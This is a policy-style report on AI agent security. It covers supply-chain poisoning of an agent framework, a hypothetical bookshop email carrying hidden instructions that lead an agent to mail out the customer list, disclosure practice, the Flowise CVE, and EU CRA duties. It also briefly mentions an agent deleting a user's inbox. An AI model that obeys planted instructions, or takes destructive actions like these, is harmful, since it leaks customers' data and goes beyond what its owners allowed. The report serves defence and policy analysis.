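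The risk from add-ons extends to the packages developers use to build agents. In November, attackers published two poisoned releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The releases stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub's build system as soon as Python started, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). Developers had more reason to trust this package than a stranger's skill because it carried Microsoft's name.

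Accepting any version of a package counted as a low-severity problem in the study of skills, but in this case it could decide who was exposed. A project that automatically installed the newest release could have received the malware, while one pinned to an earlier version would not have. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to check for new releases and decide when to install them.

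## Who is responsible for finding, reporting and fixing the flaws?

Someone has to check an agent's packages for new releases, but each of the companies and people involved in an agent platform can easily assume that another is doing it. Prompt injection makes responsibility harder to assign, because an attack can pass through everyone's part of the system without any part malfunctioning.

### One email, six parties

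Suppose a stranger sends the bookshop an email with hidden instructions to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address. An employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's inbox. The agent reads the email and sends the list.

| Party | What it could have done | Why that might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in emails | Training makes attacks rarer but doesn't rule them out |
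| Platform operator | Ask a person before the agent writes to a new address | The person may approve without reading |
| Author of the email tool or skill | Include a setting that limits recipients and attachments | The shop has to find the setting and use it |
| Database host | Keep tables closed by default and offer narrow keys | The shop may still give the agent a key to everything |
| The bookshop, which deploys the agent | Let the agent open only the sender's orders and write only to addresses on file | Someone has to know how to set this up |
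| The employee, as end user | Refuse the request to send the list | The platform may never ask |

The bookshop's own limits would have been the most reliable protection, because they work even if the model obeys the email. But the shop probably knows much less about prompt injection than its software suppliers do. The model's developer knows far more, but can't know who should receive this shop's customer list.

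### Who should carry the burden?

Cloud companies have long divided security between themselves and their customers. Under Amazon and Microsoft's published shared responsibility models, the provider broadly secures the machines and the software that runs the service, while customers look after their own data, accounts and settings. Supabase and Lovable took a similar position on missing database rules. This division works well for customers who understand their settings.

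The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among more parties, according to what each controls. In its June 2026 brief, the Forum expects model developers to keep improving resistance to injection and to anticipate how others will use their models. Deployers should limit an agent's access, isolate its code and watch for unusual behaviour. Users decide which permissions to grant, and each permission increases the possible damage.

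The brief defines tool providers but gives them no specific duties, which is surprising because it also warns that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions. The Forum represents AI developers, who may benefit from a division of responsibility that leaves much of the work to deployers and users.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM think that deployers and users can't take on this responsibility. They argue that AI developers often rely on vague instructions to the model for security, or leave it to end users who can't fully assess the risks, and that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure. They therefore want ready-made parts, such as a hardened sandbox that can be added with a simple call, so that developers don't have to become experts in prompt injection.

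Supabase's new defaults support their case, because they protect some site owners who have never heard of row-level security.

But a ready-made sandbox wouldn't have stopped the bookshop's leak, because the agent used its ordinary email tool. An email tool that sends only to known customers by default would have stopped it, although the shop would still have to supply the customer list. Shared components also spread their own flaws to the deployers who use them, as Google's single environment for Dialogflow chatbots did. Ready-made components can greatly reduce the deployer's work, but some decisions depend on facts that only the deployer knows.

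### How disclosure works for ordinary software

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually report it privately to its maintainers. The maintainers reproduce the flaw, write a fix and agree with the finder on a publication date. They then release a new version and an advisory, and users check whether they need to update.

In coordinated disclosure, finders report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and aim to give users a fix before most attackers learn of it. Many finders also set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish anyway, so maintainers can't ignore a report indefinitely.

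This process suits the conventional parts of an agent platform, and OpenClaw's developers have published hundreds of advisories through it. It works less well for flaws in the agent's behaviour.

### Where agents don't fit

An injection that worked for the reporter may fail when the developer runs the same text. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a developer needs about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Checking a fix takes a similar number. A useful report therefore includes the model, its settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

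Customers of a hosted agent usually have no version number to compare with an advisory, and the operator can change the model, its instructions or its filters without telling them. An advantage of hosting is that one repair, such as OpenAI's fix for AgentForger, protects every customer without anyone having to install it. But customers who never hear of a flaw don't know to search their records for signs that someone exploited it. Flaws in hosted services can receive CVEs, as some in Dialogflow have, but SalesBleed has none.

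Developers may also reject a report because they consider the behaviour expected. They may argue that models are known to follow planted text sometimes, and that the owner chose to connect the agent to a mailbox. OpenClaw's team closed many reports on similar grounds.

The fix depends on whether the attack got past a limit that the platform was supposed to enforce. If the bookshop had restricted its agent to listed recipients and the email got around the restriction, a check is faulty and someone can repair it. If no restriction existed, the shop needs to change its set-up, and an advisory would have no faulty code to identify. The shop still needs to hear about the risk, but the usual process includes no obvious way to inform it.

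*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argued in April that agents need new disclosure frameworks. The same issue reported that OpenAI had launched a bounty programme for safety problems, which may accept some reports of flaws in agents.

### Counting incidents

These gaps make public counts of AI incidents hard to interpret. The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes regular round-ups, and it states that the first one of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April and is "not designed to be an exhaustive report". Claw Times, a news site, lists eight incidents from that round-up and gives a CVE number for only one.

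One in eight is therefore not a general rate, and some of the incidents were never likely to receive a CVE. In one, attackers used Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. In another, an OpenClaw agent deleted everything in a user's inbox. Neither description identifies faulty code. GrafanaGhost is a more relevant example of the disclosure problem, because it involved an indirect prompt injection that could extract data through the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring program.

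The total of eight also depends on what the editors chose to include. Over much of the same period, researchers collected 470 advisories for OpenClaw alone. OWASP selected six cases for its second round-up, but this doesn't mean attacks became less common.

OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. Successful attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them, and the records don't show which.

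### Six months between patch and attack

The incident with a CVE involved Flowise, an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. One block connects an agent to an outside MCP server using settings the user types in. According to SecurityWeek, Flowise passed those settings to a function that ran them as JavaScript. An attacker could enter code instead of settings and take over the server running Flowise.

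OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the public record to 22 September 2025 and rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the highest possible score. The score is based on an attacker needing no account, although Flowise's own advisory says an API token is required. The developers released the fixed version, 3.0.6, the same month.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, first detected exploitation in April 2026, more than six months later. According to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, the activity came from a single address on the Starlink satellite network. VulnCheck also found 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, whether or not they still had the flaw. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since VulnCheck can report only what its own sensors record.

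Owners can't rely on having six months to update. *Policy Pulse* reported that attackers took only 20 hours to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a similar tool.

Flowise's developers published a fix well before the first known attack, but whoever ran each installation had to apply it. Someone who set up Flowise for a quick demonstration might not have known that an update existed. The operator of a hosted version could have updated every customer at once. For software that people run themselves, automatic updates or a prominent warning inside the program would help owners who don't read advisories.

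### What the law requires

The main new legal duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), while NIST and OWASP offer guidance.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| CRA reporting duty | Tell the authorities about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Yes, since 11 September 2026, for manufacturers of covered products |
| Most other CRA duties | Assess risks, meet security requirements and handle vulnerabilities | Yes, from 11 December 2027 |
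| NIST's security frameworks | Apply controls to infrastructure, identity and software development | Generally not for private companies |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Identify and reduce ten kinds of risk | No |

Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Manufacturers file through a portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened on the day the duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the portal didn't accept voluntary reports at launch, so it gave outside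 researchers no new way to report a flaw.

The duty applies to products that were already on sale, including those their makers no longer support, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. But a vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A researcher's discovery like SalesBleed, with no known attacks, therefore wouldn't trigger the duty. Exploitation that a manufacturer knew about before the duty began is also excluded, which would probably rule out the April attacks on Flowise.

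The CRA leaves out many agent platforms. It covers software that people install or otherwise run on their own systems, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to work. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside the law, according to non-binding Commission guidance from July 2026 that Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. On this reading, the CRA would cover a personal assistant that a company sells for use on the owner's computer, but probably not a website like Moltbook or a hosted agent builder. Customers of hosted services, who are least able to check for flaws themselves, therefore get less help from the CRA.

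The CRA has separate rules for open-source projects. A private individual who gives software away has no duties, but anyone who charges for it counts as a manufacturer. An organisation that publishes both a free and a paid version has lighter duties for the free one, as its "steward". Stewards' reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027. A company that builds open-source parts into its own product must check those parts and remains responsible for the whole product.

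It is less clear whether a manufacturer has to report a successful prompt injection. ENISA counts an incident as severe if it harms a product's ability to protect sensitive data, which seems to describe an installed assistant that leaks a customer list. The manufacturer could argue that the assistant worked as designed and that its owner gave it too much access. An incident can be reported without a CVE number, which is optional on the reporting form.

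From December 2027, manufacturers must also test their products regularly and update the tests for new threats. Orrick notes that repeating unchanged tests isn't enough. This requirement suits prompt injection because fixed tests overstate how well a product resists it.

Hosted platforms and their customers have other legal duties. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to report a leak to the regulator. In the email example, that organisation would be the bookshop, even if the flaw was in another company's product.

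### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

NIST has acknowledged that agents need their own identity and authorization frameworks, according to the *Week of February 17, 2026* (2026) issue of Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's existing frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. These include the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and can help a platform owner choose controls for servers and accounts.

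The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The first entry is agent goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems.

No law requires a platform to follow OWASP's guidance, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract. The contract should name the controls the customer expects and require test results, because a supplier can claim to have "addressed" a list of risks without changing much. The bookshop could usefully require that the agent be unable to email any address the shop hasn't approved, and that the supplier demonstrate this with an attempted attack.
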